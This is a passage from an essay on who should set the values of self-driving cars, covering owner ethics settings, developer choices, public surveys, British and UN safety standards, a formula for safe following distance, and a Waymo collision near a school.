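and takes the cheaper path. Suppose *x* is 0.6. A 50% chance of killing the passenger costs 0.30 and a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian costs 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying is 70%, the second cost drops to 0.28 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would still swerve. At *x* = 0.99, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk.

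A developer could train on this setting, for instance by giving the policy *x* as an extra input and weighting injuries by it in the reward. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should tolerate a setting as selfish as 0.99. They want legislation or the courts to decide how much selfishness is too much, they expect selfish owners to pay more for insurance, and they would hold the manufacturer liable for a knob that allows an illegal choice. The state would then set the range, and the owner would choose within it. Lin (2014), in *Here’s a terrible idea*, warns that if the setting relieves the company of responsibility, the blame may fall on the owner alone.

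### Why everyone might want less choice

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller oppose personal settings even for people who would like them. They argue that such settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

Pan (2022) outlines an example in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper. Three people travel in two cars, one alone and two together, and each person is equally likely to be in any of the places. One car has to be sacrificed, and each car is equally likely to be the one whose software makes the choice. If every car minimises deaths, the person travelling alone always dies, so there is one death. If every car protects its own passengers, one person dies half the time and two die the other half, an average of 1.5 deaths.

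The same assumptions give each traveller's chance of dying in such a dilemma:

| Your setting | Everyone else is impartial | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 33% | 67% |
| Selfish | 17% | 50% |

The selfish setting is better for you in both columns of the table, because it saves you when you are alone and your car makes the choice. The same is true for everyone else, but if everyone chooses it, each person faces a 50% risk when it could have been 33%. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should prescribe one setting for all cars, which would minimise the harm to everyone affected.

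The argument from self-interest assumes that people are equally likely to be in any position. Someone who always rides alone would die in every one of these dilemmas under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if everybody were selfish, so that person has no selfish reason to support the rule. A pedestrian has a strong selfish reason to support it, because nobody's selfish setting protects pedestrians. The argument therefore works for people whose position on the road keeps changing, and anyone else would have to accept the rule because it is fair.

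Another objection is practical. Contissa and colleagues worry that people would refuse to buy cars with a compulsory impartial setting and keep driving themselves, which could cause more deaths than the setting prevented. That is possible, but these people would be giving up better protection in everyday traffic because of a situation they will almost certainly never face.

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both settings chosen by the owner and settings imposed by the state. He argues that a selfish owner uses other people merely as a means of survival, and that a state that sacrifices one person to save several also uses that person merely as a means. He adds that utilitarians, who judge actions by their total consequences, should be wary too. Most of them would not let a hospital kill one healthy patient for organs that could save five others, since people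 would become afraid of hospitals. He proposes that cars have no programmed rule that lets them choose one life over another.

That may be workable in software that engineers write by hand, but it is harder with a learned driving policy. A developer can decline to write a rule about whose life comes first, but the trained policy will still do one thing or the other in front of the tunnel, depending on its training data and on how the reward function scores collisions. Nobody will have chosen the result, and it may well be unknown until it happens.

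### The driving styles on sale

The closest thing owners have to a control over the car's values is a choice of driving style. Tesla's Full Self-Driving has profiles such as Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, the last of which Tesla brought back in October 2025. According to the release notes quoted in EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025), Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. One owner reported during a test that the car was doing 65 miles an hour in a 35 zone while its screen showed the correct limit.

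The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, asked Tesla for information about the mode. It also said that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic law (Carrier Management, 2025). Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes.

Owners have since lost some of their control. Tesla used to let them cap how far the car would exceed the speed limit, but removed the cap in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*. Fixed profiles have replaced it. TechRadar's *I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on* describes a journalist whose car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone on the Standard profile. In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla at 64 miles an hour in a 45 zone, where it had about twice the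 kinetic energy it would have had at the limit. The driver blamed the software, and the police replied that the driver is still legally responsible. That seems legally right for a system that needs constant supervision, but Tesla had decided which speeds the Standard profile would allow.

In Europe the dispute is about whether such functions should be on the road at all. In September 2026, ahead of discussions on approving Tesla's system across the European Union, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, urged the European Commission and the member states to reject two of the system's speed functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026).

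Another comment on the Uehiro blog describes a nearly identical problem. Suppose manufacturers found that driving at 80% of the speed limit would prevent nearly all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists but make journeys take 25% longer. Should owners be allowed to switch this off? The commenter expects that most would, because drivers already speed to save time. This choice seems unlike a personal decision about the end of one's life, because a fast profile may reflect the owner's values but also endangers pedestrians, who have no say in it. The case for owner choice is therefore strongest where owners bear most of the burden themselves, such as when they choose a slower profile than the default or a longer route with fewer junctions.

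### The developer

The arguments for letting the developer choose the values are mostly practical. Only the developer can see how a change in the reward alters driving over millions of miles. Pedestrians can also predict cars more easily if all the cars behave alike than if each one follows its owner's preferences.

A developer also views risk differently from a passenger, because it is concerned with a whole fleet rather than one trip. Training normally maximises the average reward, which makes a policy risk-neutral, so it treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points as being as bad as losing 1 point for certain. Many people would take the certain loss. Thoma argues in *Risk imposition by artificial agents* that such caution is neither irrational nor always immoral, so building risk-neutral machines is a substantial value choice, though it can look like a technical default. A developer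 that faces the same gamble a million times can expect roughly the average result and has good reason to use the average as its guide, but a person at a crosswalk faces the gamble only once. How cautious the car should be therefore depends partly on whom it acts for.

The main objection to letting developers decide is that their customers are passengers, not the pedestrians a car might hit. Contissa and colleagues point out that passengers choose which car to buy or hire, so developers who were free to choose the values would come under pressure to favour passengers.

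*Self-driving cars the first potentially deadly robots* (2015), an opinion piece in Fortune, proposes that each car company have a review board like the ones that must approve research on hospital patients. Its members would come from the public, government, law and ethics, and the law would set standards for the board's membership and how it worked. Such a board could ask an engineer why *C* is 100 and not 80,000, which would already be an improvement. But two companies' boards could still reach different answers, so a pedestrian's safety at the same crosswalk might depend on which company's car was coming.

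Developers at least produce definite instructions, such as the fixed deductions that Waymo's raters apply. But people outside the company may have no reason to accept those instructions.

### The public's preferences

If everyone on the road bears some of the risk, perhaps everyone should have a vote. An ordinary election can't settle what a car should do in thousands of different situations, but a model of the voters might. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a system of this kind in 2018, using answers that 1.3 million people had given to the Moral Machine, an online survey about unavoidable crashes. It works in four steps:

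1. Each voter chooses between pairs of outcomes.
2. A program fits a model to each voter's choices. The model gives a weight to every feature of an outcome, such as the number of people who die, and can predict how that voter would judge a pair they never saw.
3. The program averages the voters' weights into a single model of the whole group.
4. When a dilemma arises, the system scores the available options with the combined model and picks the highest.

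Fitting a separate model to each person shows whether voters disagree with each other or are unsure, which a pooled score cannot show. But the averaging in step 3 hides this difference.

How the program combines the votes can also decide the result. Suppose 100 voters consider the case of the parked van. The models of 60 voters score holding speed 0.5 points above slowing down, which means each would choose it about 62% of the time. The models of the other 40 score slowing down 3 points higher, which means each would choose it about 95% of the time. Holding speed wins a majority vote 60 to 40, but slowing down wins by 0.9 points if the program averages the scores. Someone must choose between these methods before the election, without a vote on which to use. The 3-point lead doesn't prove that the 40 care more, since it shows only that they answer more consistently.

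Millar opposes polling people and building the majority's answer into every car, because a large minority would then ride in cars that violate their convictions. Close to 40% of the readers polled on the tunnel problem chose to swerve into the wall. Bracanović objects that a majority can be wrong. A referendum on abortion or capital punishment measures what most people think, and the losing side doesn't usually conclude that its ethical view was mistaken.

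Julian Savulescu and colleagues take a middle position, in which public preferences count as evidence but need ethical filtering before they become policy. Suppose the fitted models showed that voters would leave less room for a pedestrian who looked homeless. No serious moral theory supports that preference, so it should be excluded however many people share it. A preference for cars to slow down near schools would pass easily. Someone has to decide what to exclude, and a committee of ethicists has no more of a mandate than a committee of engineers. The best reply is that a committee can publish its reasons for others to challenge, whereas an average of 1.3 million sets of weights gives no reasons.

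The voting system always returns an answer, so it gives the car a definite instruction. But the voters judged crashes with known victims, and their votes don't show how many seconds of delay they would accept when there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person is behind a van.

### Elected government and reasons everyone can share

Johannes Himmelreich argues that the debate has relied too heavily on moral theories and surveys, and needs political philosophy. A moral theory is supposed to identify the right thing for a person to do, but the rules for self-driving cars are a collective decision among people who will continue to disagree about what is right. They need a rule that the losing side can accept as legitimate, just as a driver who thinks a speed limit is too low can still accept that the council had the right to set it.

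Claudia Brändle and Michael Schmidt draw on the American political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought that citizens of a free society will always hold different religions and philosophies, and that laws should therefore rest on public reason, meaning reasons that people can accept without adopting someone else's view of life. Brändle and Schmidt propose deriving the rules for cars from moral beliefs that these different views already share, such as the equal standing of persons.

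Under public reason, a developer couldn't justify giving pedestrians at the crosswalk less weight because they hadn't paid for the car, or giving people of one faith more weight. Nearly anyone can accept that the car should slow down because somebody could be behind the van and their life counts as much as the passenger's. But that reason doesn't settle whether to slow to 25 miles an hour or to 15, and there are decent reasons for both. So public reason gives a developer limits and a procedure for deciding the rest, which in a democracy means a legislature or a regulator that answers to one.

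Derek Leben has proposed a more exact Rawlsian rule, that a car should choose whatever is best for the person who would come off worst. Contissa and colleagues test it on an example in which one pedestrian has a 90% chance of dying if the car goes straight, and three passers-by each have a 60% chance if it swerves. Under Leben's rule the car should swerve, because the highest risk anyone faces is then 60% instead of 90%, even though expected deaths double from 0.9 to 1.8. Contissa and colleagues reply that a person who didn't know which of the four they would be should prefer the car to go straight, since their chance of dying would be 22.5% instead of 45%. The rule is definite enough to program, but it is also the sort of contested doctrine that Brändle and Schmidt don't want made law merely because one school of thought favours it.

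Some people also object to government deciding these values. Bracanović cites a German ethics commission, which warned in 2017 that a state would be acting very paternalistically if it prescribed the correct choice in life-or-death situations. This objection has some force when only the passenger's life is at stake. But on a shared road, letting the owner choose imposes that choice on pedestrians, who didn't agree to it either. States also make such decisions routinely. For example, a 30 mile an hour limit in a town is a judgement about how much danger people on foot should bear so that people in cars can arrive sooner.

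Dividing the work is probably the most defensible arrangement. Elected governments would set limits and minimum weights for risks to people outside the car, developers would turn those into rewards and publish the result, and owners would make the choices that mainly affect themselves. But governments tend to write in general terms. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and a developer can't put that phrase into a reward function.

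### What 84 people in Britain made of it

The British government has asked the public what the phrase should mean. On 17 June 2026 it released a study, on a page entitled *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), to help it write the safety principles that the Act requires. The report, the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), describes six workshops with 84 people. The researchers held one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of three places: Leicester, a large city; Stirling, a small city; and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk.

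Participants discussed their own experience of the roads, looked at casualty figures and questioned an expert. They then sorted driving scenarios, worked through a journey to hospital and ranked kinds of evidence that might convince them a car was safe. They filled in surveys before and after these activities.

The workshop participants were clearest about who should set the standard. Nobody suggested private companies, and many said without prompting that firms with money at stake should stay out. When asked which single type of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world safety results. This is decent evidence that participants distrust developers, but weaker evidence that they prefer government to every other candidate, because the workshops started from a benchmark that Parliament had already written, and the department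 responsible for it had commissioned the research.

The share of participants who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Much of that rise seems to have come from the organisers showing a chart that placed careful and competent driving well above average. Many people had assumed that the words described an average driver. Even after seeing the chart, participants disagreed about how demanding the standard was. One person in Stirling wanted cars to be better than the top 5% of drivers, while another thought that half of all drivers were already careful and competent. The sample was small, and the researchers do not present it as representative of the country.

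Drivers and non-drivers also disagreed about how well people drive. In every location, most of the drivers believed that the majority of British drivers are careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. A developer that learned its values mainly from motorists would miss the non-drivers' view.

Participants described good driving by behaviour, such as leaving space, anticipating hazards and braking early, and rarely by collision rates. Their descriptions are useful to someone writing a reward function until the behaviours conflict. Non-drivers in Stirling wanted automated cars to go more slowly than human drivers. Rural drivers did not want the cars to be so cautious that they frustrated everyone behind. Rural non-drivers wanted the car to follow the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road, very closely, while rural drivers wanted it to cross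 road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it. At the parked van, the car would need to take a different speed and path through the crosswalk depending on which request it followed, and participants were not asked in the workshops to choose between them.

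## Should a self-driving car drive as people do, or as the law says?

A policy trained to imitate recorded human drivers starts out closer to what the rural drivers in the British workshops wanted than to the Highway Code, because the recorded drivers often break traffic rules and the policy learns from their driving.

### How a habit gets into the policy

Suppose a developer has recordings of 100 drivers at a quiet junction with a stop sign. Twenty stop completely and 80 roll through at 5 miles an hour. If training penalises the squared difference between the predicted speed and the recorded one, the best single prediction is the average, 4 miles an hour, which none of the drivers did. Many newer policies instead learn how likely each possible movement is. Such a policy gives rolling through a probability of 80%, and if it always picks the most likely movement, every car in the fleet rolls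 through every time, even though a fifth of the recorded drivers stopped.

The network learns to speed in the same way. If traffic usually moves at 34 miles an hour where the signs show a limit of 30, the network learns to associate a "30" sign with driving at 34. Nothing in the recordings marks that speed as illegal unless somebody adds a label.

However, engineers deliberately programmed the best-known unlawful habit in a car's software, rather than the car learning it by imitation. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because test versions of Full Self-Driving could roll through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign. Engineers had set the software to do this only below 5.6 miles an hour, on roads with limits of 30 or less, and when the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla removed the function with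 a software update. The speeding Teslas described earlier are also weak evidence about imitation, since Tesla chooses how fast each driving profile may go. These cases show that a developer may deliberately choose common practice over the law. Imitation produces the same result without anyone intending it, but that conclusion comes from how the method works, not from these cases.

### Choosing what the car copies

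The obvious remedy is to remove clips of illegal or unsafe driving from the training data, as NVIDIA's annotators did. In the stop-sign example, deleting the 80 clips of illegal driving leaves 20 clips of proper stops.

But the clips that remain may be unusual in other ways. In a large collection, many of the drivers who stopped at a junction will have stopped because somebody was crossing, so a policy trained only on them has few examples of what to do when the junction is empty. On a motorway where most people exceed the limit whenever they can, the lawful clips come largely from traffic jams, so the policy has little lawful driving at 70 miles an hour to learn from.

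A developer can avoid some of this by keeping the recording but correcting the path the policy learns to copy, for example by replacing a rolling stop with a full one. It can also label each clip as lawful or unlawful, train on all of them, and have the policy produce only lawful driving on the road. Another option is to leave the imitation training unchanged and penalise offences during reinforcement learning, but then somebody has to set the size of the penalty, as with a crash. A separate validation layer like Waymo's can also block an unlawful path after the policy generates it.

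Somebody still has to define the offences for labellers, who need to know whether 31 mph in a 30 mph zone counts as speeding, given that speed measurements have errors, and whether a car that slows to half a mile an hour has stopped. The car will learn to drive differently if labellers are told to mark only violations that look dangerous than if they are told to mark every violation. People outside the company normally can't read these instructions.

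### When breaking a rule seems sensible

Some traffic offences do no harm and may even prevent it. If a broken-down lorry blocks a lane next to a solid line, a car that will not cross the line has to wait, and the queue that forms may be more dangerous than a careful pass. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in Washington, told the American road safety regulator that traffic laws vary from place to place and often call for judgement and discretion.

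Self-driving cars must also share the road with human drivers. A driver who expects the car in front to roll through a stop sign may hit that car when it stops. One respondent to a British government call for evidence expected human drivers to become more aggressive around automated cars that seemed too cautious.

These arguments justify less than they appear to. The law already provides for the broken-down lorry, at least in Britain, where the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A developer needs to train the car on the whole rule, including its exceptions, rather than on a simplified version that the car must then break. The Alliance is right that some laws, such as a duty to drive with due care, need judgement, but obeying a sign showing 30 takes very little. If a full stop surprises the driver behind, the car can brake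 earlier and more gently.

The case for keeping up with speeding traffic is weaker still. At 34 miles an hour a car has 28% more kinetic energy than at 30. The people inside save a little time, but a pedestrian who steps out is in more danger. A fleet can also change the normal speed of traffic, because on a road with one lane in each direction, a car that keeps to the limit makes everyone behind it do the same. If developers train their cars on how traffic already behaves, and those cars make up more and more of the traffic, the cars will preserve the speeding they copied.

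Tesla's rolling stop is a harder case, since the car rolled only when it had detected nobody nearby. But a stop sign is most useful when a driver has missed someone. Stopping gives the driver, or the sensors, another second or two to spot a cyclist hidden by a hedge. The written conditions for rolling offered no protection when detection had failed.

It is reasonable for a self-driving car to break a traffic rule if doing so makes the road safer, but not if it merely saves time. Passing an obstruction with a clear view would usually qualify. Such exceptions belong in published law, where a cyclist or a court can find them, because a developer that writes its own exceptions is deciding which laws its customers have to obey.

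### What counts as driving well enough

Traffic law doesn't settle how well a car must drive, since a car can pass the parked van at exactly 30 without breaking the speed limit. In a joint report in January 2022, Britain's two law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, considered three broader standards. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on the draft safety principles, lists them: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, and safer overall than the average human driver.

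The average driver is the easiest standard to measure a car against, but the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If these drivers did a tenth of all driving and caused half of all crashes, the others would cause the other half over nine tenths of the driving, which is 56% of the average crash rate. A car with 70% of the average rate would then be safer than the average driver but crash about a quarter more often than a sober, attentive one. A car could also beat the average by being much safer than human drivers on motorways, even if it was more dangerous around cyclists.

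Waymo's cars already seem to be safer than the average human driver. The Department for Transport cites research by the company covering 56.7 million miles with no human driver, in which its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The department notes that these results come from one company and from another country.

A standard based on a driver who never causes an at-fault accident measures blame instead of harm. It sounds much stricter, because almost anyone who drives long enough makes a mistake. But a car that brakes hard for no good reason and gets hit from behind may well escape blame, however often this happens. Censi and colleagues' planner similarly chose a harder impact to avoid blame.

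The careful and competent driver is a standard of behaviour, so an assessor can apply it to a drive on which nothing went wrong. Passing the van too fast is careless even if nobody was behind it. But people disagree about what "careful and competent" means. The Dutch vehicle authority has a fairly concrete answer for automated lane-keeping systems, which is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

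When the Law Commissions consulted on the three options, every respondent agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions were divided beyond that. The commissions left the choice to the government. Of those who responded to a later proposal to adopt the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% supported it and 39% opposed it.

### Britain's draft principles

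The draft that the department published for consultation on 17 June 2026 sets a minimum standard "equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers". The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a higher standard.

The department had asked for views in 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. According to the Department for Transport's summary, some respondents thought that comparison with human drivers would lock in an unambitious standard, and pointed out that the public expects far more of railways and airlines. The department replies in the consultation paper that nobody has defined a higher standard. Respondents who described better-than-careful driving mostly listed the same behaviours as those who described careful driving. The department also wants to match the United Nations rules, and expects a stricter British standard to delay the cars and their safety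 benefits. The argument about delay works only if cars that just meet the standard are much safer than the traffic they join. The department thinks they will be, because the average includes impaired and distracted drivers.

Some people had asked for a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this mainly because it has to decide on a vehicle before many are on the road. For example, suppose careful drivers cause one death every 200 million miles. A fleet that was exactly as safe would have about a 5% chance of covering 600 million miles without a death, so it would take about 600 million miles without a death to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that a fleet was no worse. A trial of 100 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 120 years to cover that distance.

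The department adds that police collision records are incomplete, and that risk varies so much between types of road that any benchmark would be disputed. These are good reasons not to demand a numerical benchmark before approval, but they are less convincing afterwards, because minor collisions are far more common than deaths and a large fleet would soon have enough of them to compare. The transport secretary must report on the fleet's performance every year, but under the draft no particular figure would count as failure.

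The draft has ten principles about behaviour instead of a target. Two of them, 6 and 7, concern risk to different groups of road users. Principle 1 is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including speed limits, signs and road markings. It contains no exception for keeping up with other traffic, so a driving profile that exceeds the speed limit would be hard to defend. But the transport secretary only has to give the principles "particular regard". Under the Act, a vehicle also counts as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low, so someone will have to decide how many offences are acceptable.

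Principle 10 comes closest to a rule about imitation. It requires cars to suit the places where they operate. If an assessment compares a car with human drivers or uses data from them, the data should come from comparable places, so recordings from Arizona would be little help in assessing a car for Leicester. The data should also represent British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", which would exclude the 80 people who rolled through the stop sign.

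The principle covers the evidence for judging a vehicle, but it may not cover the recordings a developer trains on. A developer could presumably train on ordinary traffic, including speeding, and then correct the car's driving until it performed well against lawful drivers. That may be acceptable if the correction works. Lawful drivers are also hard to find, because few people obey every rule for a whole journey. An assessor would probably have to select lawful stretches of driving instead, and would then face the same problem as the developer, because those stretches may come mostly from slow traffic.

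### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, adopted two texts on automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they have much the same technical content but different legal force. UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. The European Union and Japan belong to that system. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law. The British consultation paper gives early 2027 as the expected date for Regulation 185 to come into force.

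Its standard is almost the same as Britain's. The draft wording that the department quotes requires, "as a general concept", a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. The phrase "as a general concept" leaves much open to interpretation. *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises guidance that Britain proposed in May 2026. Each manufacturer would explain how it had applied the concept. It might compare the car with a reference driver, meaning a modelled human with a set reaction time and braking force, or check it against a list of behaviours. Another version that GlobalAutoRegs summarises does not presume any approach to be better than the others. Two manufacturers could then satisfy the same rule with different ideas of a careful driver.

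The manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. One claim might be that the car copes with pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. The argument would be that the tests cover the speeds and distances that matter, and the evidence would be results from simulation, a test track and public roads. The authority reviews the case and can ask for demonstrations or more tests. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, record safety data in the vehicle, and report serious events after the cars are on sale.

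The authority has no pass mark. The law firm Sidley points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft Global Technical Regulation contained requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" but no objective, quantitative ones. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that nobody can yet measure a competent and careful driver, and that a flat ban on causing collisions ignores blocked sensors and the physics of stopping. It preferred to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, but that is no easier to measure, and some respondents in Britain thought the phrase too vague to use. Britain has also found requirements in Regulation 185 that come with no method for an authority to assess them, according to a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

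A car that kept learning on the road might no longer drive as it did when an authority approved it. According to a working paper on artificial intelligence in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not train themselves in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which the developer has to validate, have assessed again and release as a controlled update under UN Regulation 156, the existing rule on vehicle software. Cars can still collect recordings for the next version. On this account, a nervous driver's braking could affect the fleet only after somebody had retrained and rechecked the driving policy. The working paper is not law, however, and regulators are still discussing how much checking each update needs. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed inspecting how developers manage their data, models and changes, partly so that updated models would not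 need fresh approval.

In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised a related problem with cars that use a single network from sensors to steering, noting that the network's decisions are hard to interpret, reproduce and trace after an accident. It proposed examining whether such networks need their own rules. An engineer could remove Tesla's rolling stop by finding and deleting the written conditions for it. But an inspector who suspects that a network has learned the same habit from recordings can only check by watching the car drive through many junctions.

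### The judgements inside a formula

A developer might try to avoid vague words by using mathematics. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver assistance and self-driving technology, proposed a set of mathematical rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules define what a car must do to avoid causing a crash. The simplest one gives the distance a car must keep behind another vehicle.

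The formula assumes a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating during its response time and only then brakes. The safe distance is whatever lets it stop without touching the car in front:

distance = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *w* is the speed of the car in front, ρ is the response time, *a* is the acceleration during that time, *b* is the braking of the car behind, and *B* is the braking of the car in front. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

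Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, or about 34 miles an hour, when the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, so it travels 7.75 metres and reaches 16 metres per second before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 32 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 14.1 metres, so the safe distance between them is 25.7 metres. If the car behind brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the safe distance falls to 15.0 metres.

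A developer cannot calculate which braking figure to use. Most cars can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road, so 15 metres may be enough in good conditions. Assuming 4 m/s² allows for rain, worn tyres, and a passenger standing in a minibus, but other drivers will pull into the longer gap and force the car to drop back. Both distances are shorter than the two-second gap that the Highway Code advises on faster roads, which would be 30 metres here. The advantage of the formula is that a regulator can see the assumption and dispute it, whereas a car trained on recordings may follow at 15 metres simply because most drivers do.

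In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures asked UN negotiators to include animals in Regulation 185's definition of road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that some other participants wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and that the group postponed the decision.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires care where the view is blocked, so the car needs an assumption about how people it cannot see will move. It can pass a parked van faster if it assumes that anyone behind the van will walk than if it assumes that a child might run.

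### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings based on video from the school and the car. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between the front of it and a large SUV, into the path of the Waymo car. The car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, but it had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier.

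Waymo said after the crash that its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the girl. According to Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If the model is right, the car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy when it hit her with a human driving.

But the modelled human arrives at the same speed as the car, so the comparison tests only how fast each driver reacts once the child appears, not whether either should have been going more slowly. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened its investigation on that second point. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

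Approaching two miles an hour slower might have prevented the collision. Over a given distance, hard braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. The car slowed from 17 to 6 miles an hour, a reduction of 289 − 36 = 253. At 15 miles an hour, the square of its speed would have been only 225, so if it had begun to brake equally hard at the same place, it would have stopped before it reached her. This calculation is rough, since the real timing would have been a little different, and it relies on Waymo's figure of 6 miles an hour.

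The limit 40 feet back was also 15 miles an hour. The published figures suggest that Waymo's car sped up because the slower zone had ended, not that it had been speeding inside the zone, since a car can gain two miles an hour in 40 feet with gentle acceleration. A child is as likely to run out just past the sign as just before it, and a careful driver who could see a line of parents' cars would probably have passed them before speeding up. In NHTSA's account, written within days of the crash, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's later account describes a queue of cars and a child getting out of one of them, which would have been a more obvious warning.

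Waymo does well by the standard of the average driver, since one minor injury hardly changes a fleet's record and many people would have hit the girl harder. Whether it matches a driver who causes no at-fault accidents depends on how a court would divide the blame between a child who crossed away from a junction and a car travelling 8 mph under the limit. Only the careful and competent standard focuses on the approach speed. On the preliminary facts, a careful driver would probably have been going slower, but neither agency had concluded this in the findings described here, and driving at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone does show some caution.

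Removing unlawful driving from the training data would not have corrected this. Parents who pass a school at 17 or 20 miles an hour where the limit is 25 are sober, attentive and within the law, so the filter in principle 10 would keep their recordings. If the car is to pass the queue at 12 miles an hour, a developer has to decide that those parents are driving too fast, and then label their driving or write the reward accordingly.

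## When a crash cannot be avoided, may the car favour its passengers?

Even a car that passes a line of parents' cars at 12 miles an hour may one day be unable to avoid hitting a child. In the simplest version of the problem, a self-driving car with one passenger rounds a bend and finds ten pedestrians in the road, too close for it to stop. The car can only continue, which is certain to kill all ten, or swerve into a wall, which is certain to kill the passenger.

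Real emergencies usually leave more options than that, because the car can brake. At 30 miles an hour, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in a little over 11 metres. If a child appears 8 metres ahead and the car brakes at once, it reaches the child at about 16 miles an hour, having lost 70% of its kinetic energy. The dilemma leaves out brakes and uncertainty to isolate the moral question of whether a car may protect the person inside it at the expense of people outside.

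### Approving of a car and buying it

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) put versions of this dilemma to Americans in six online surveys. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay, and paid them 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

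Approval depended heavily on the number of pedestrians saved. When sacrificing the passenger would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved. The others may have thought that a passenger deserves some priority, or they may have seen no point in swerving to replace one death with another. The surveys don't distinguish between these explanations.

People approved of a car that would sacrifice its passenger to save more lives, but they were much less keen to own one. In one survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several kinds of car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy. In another survey, respondents imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy different cars, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers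 and 19 for one that minimised deaths.

A law could require every car to minimise deaths, but respondents disliked that too. Their average support stayed below the middle of the scale in every scenario, and their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore share Contissa and colleagues' worry that such a law could lead to deaths by delaying safer cars. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, self-driving cars would halve that number, and the law would prevent another five deaths a year. Each week of delay would then lead to nearly ten deaths, more than the law would prevent in a year.

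The weak point in the argument is the evidence that people would refuse to buy. Respondents imagined their own certain death, sometimes with a relative beside them, and then rated how likely they were to buy. A real buyer would also consider the price, and a taxi passenger is only choosing a ride. Bonnefon and colleagues say the gap reflects opinion at the very start of a public debate and may not last.

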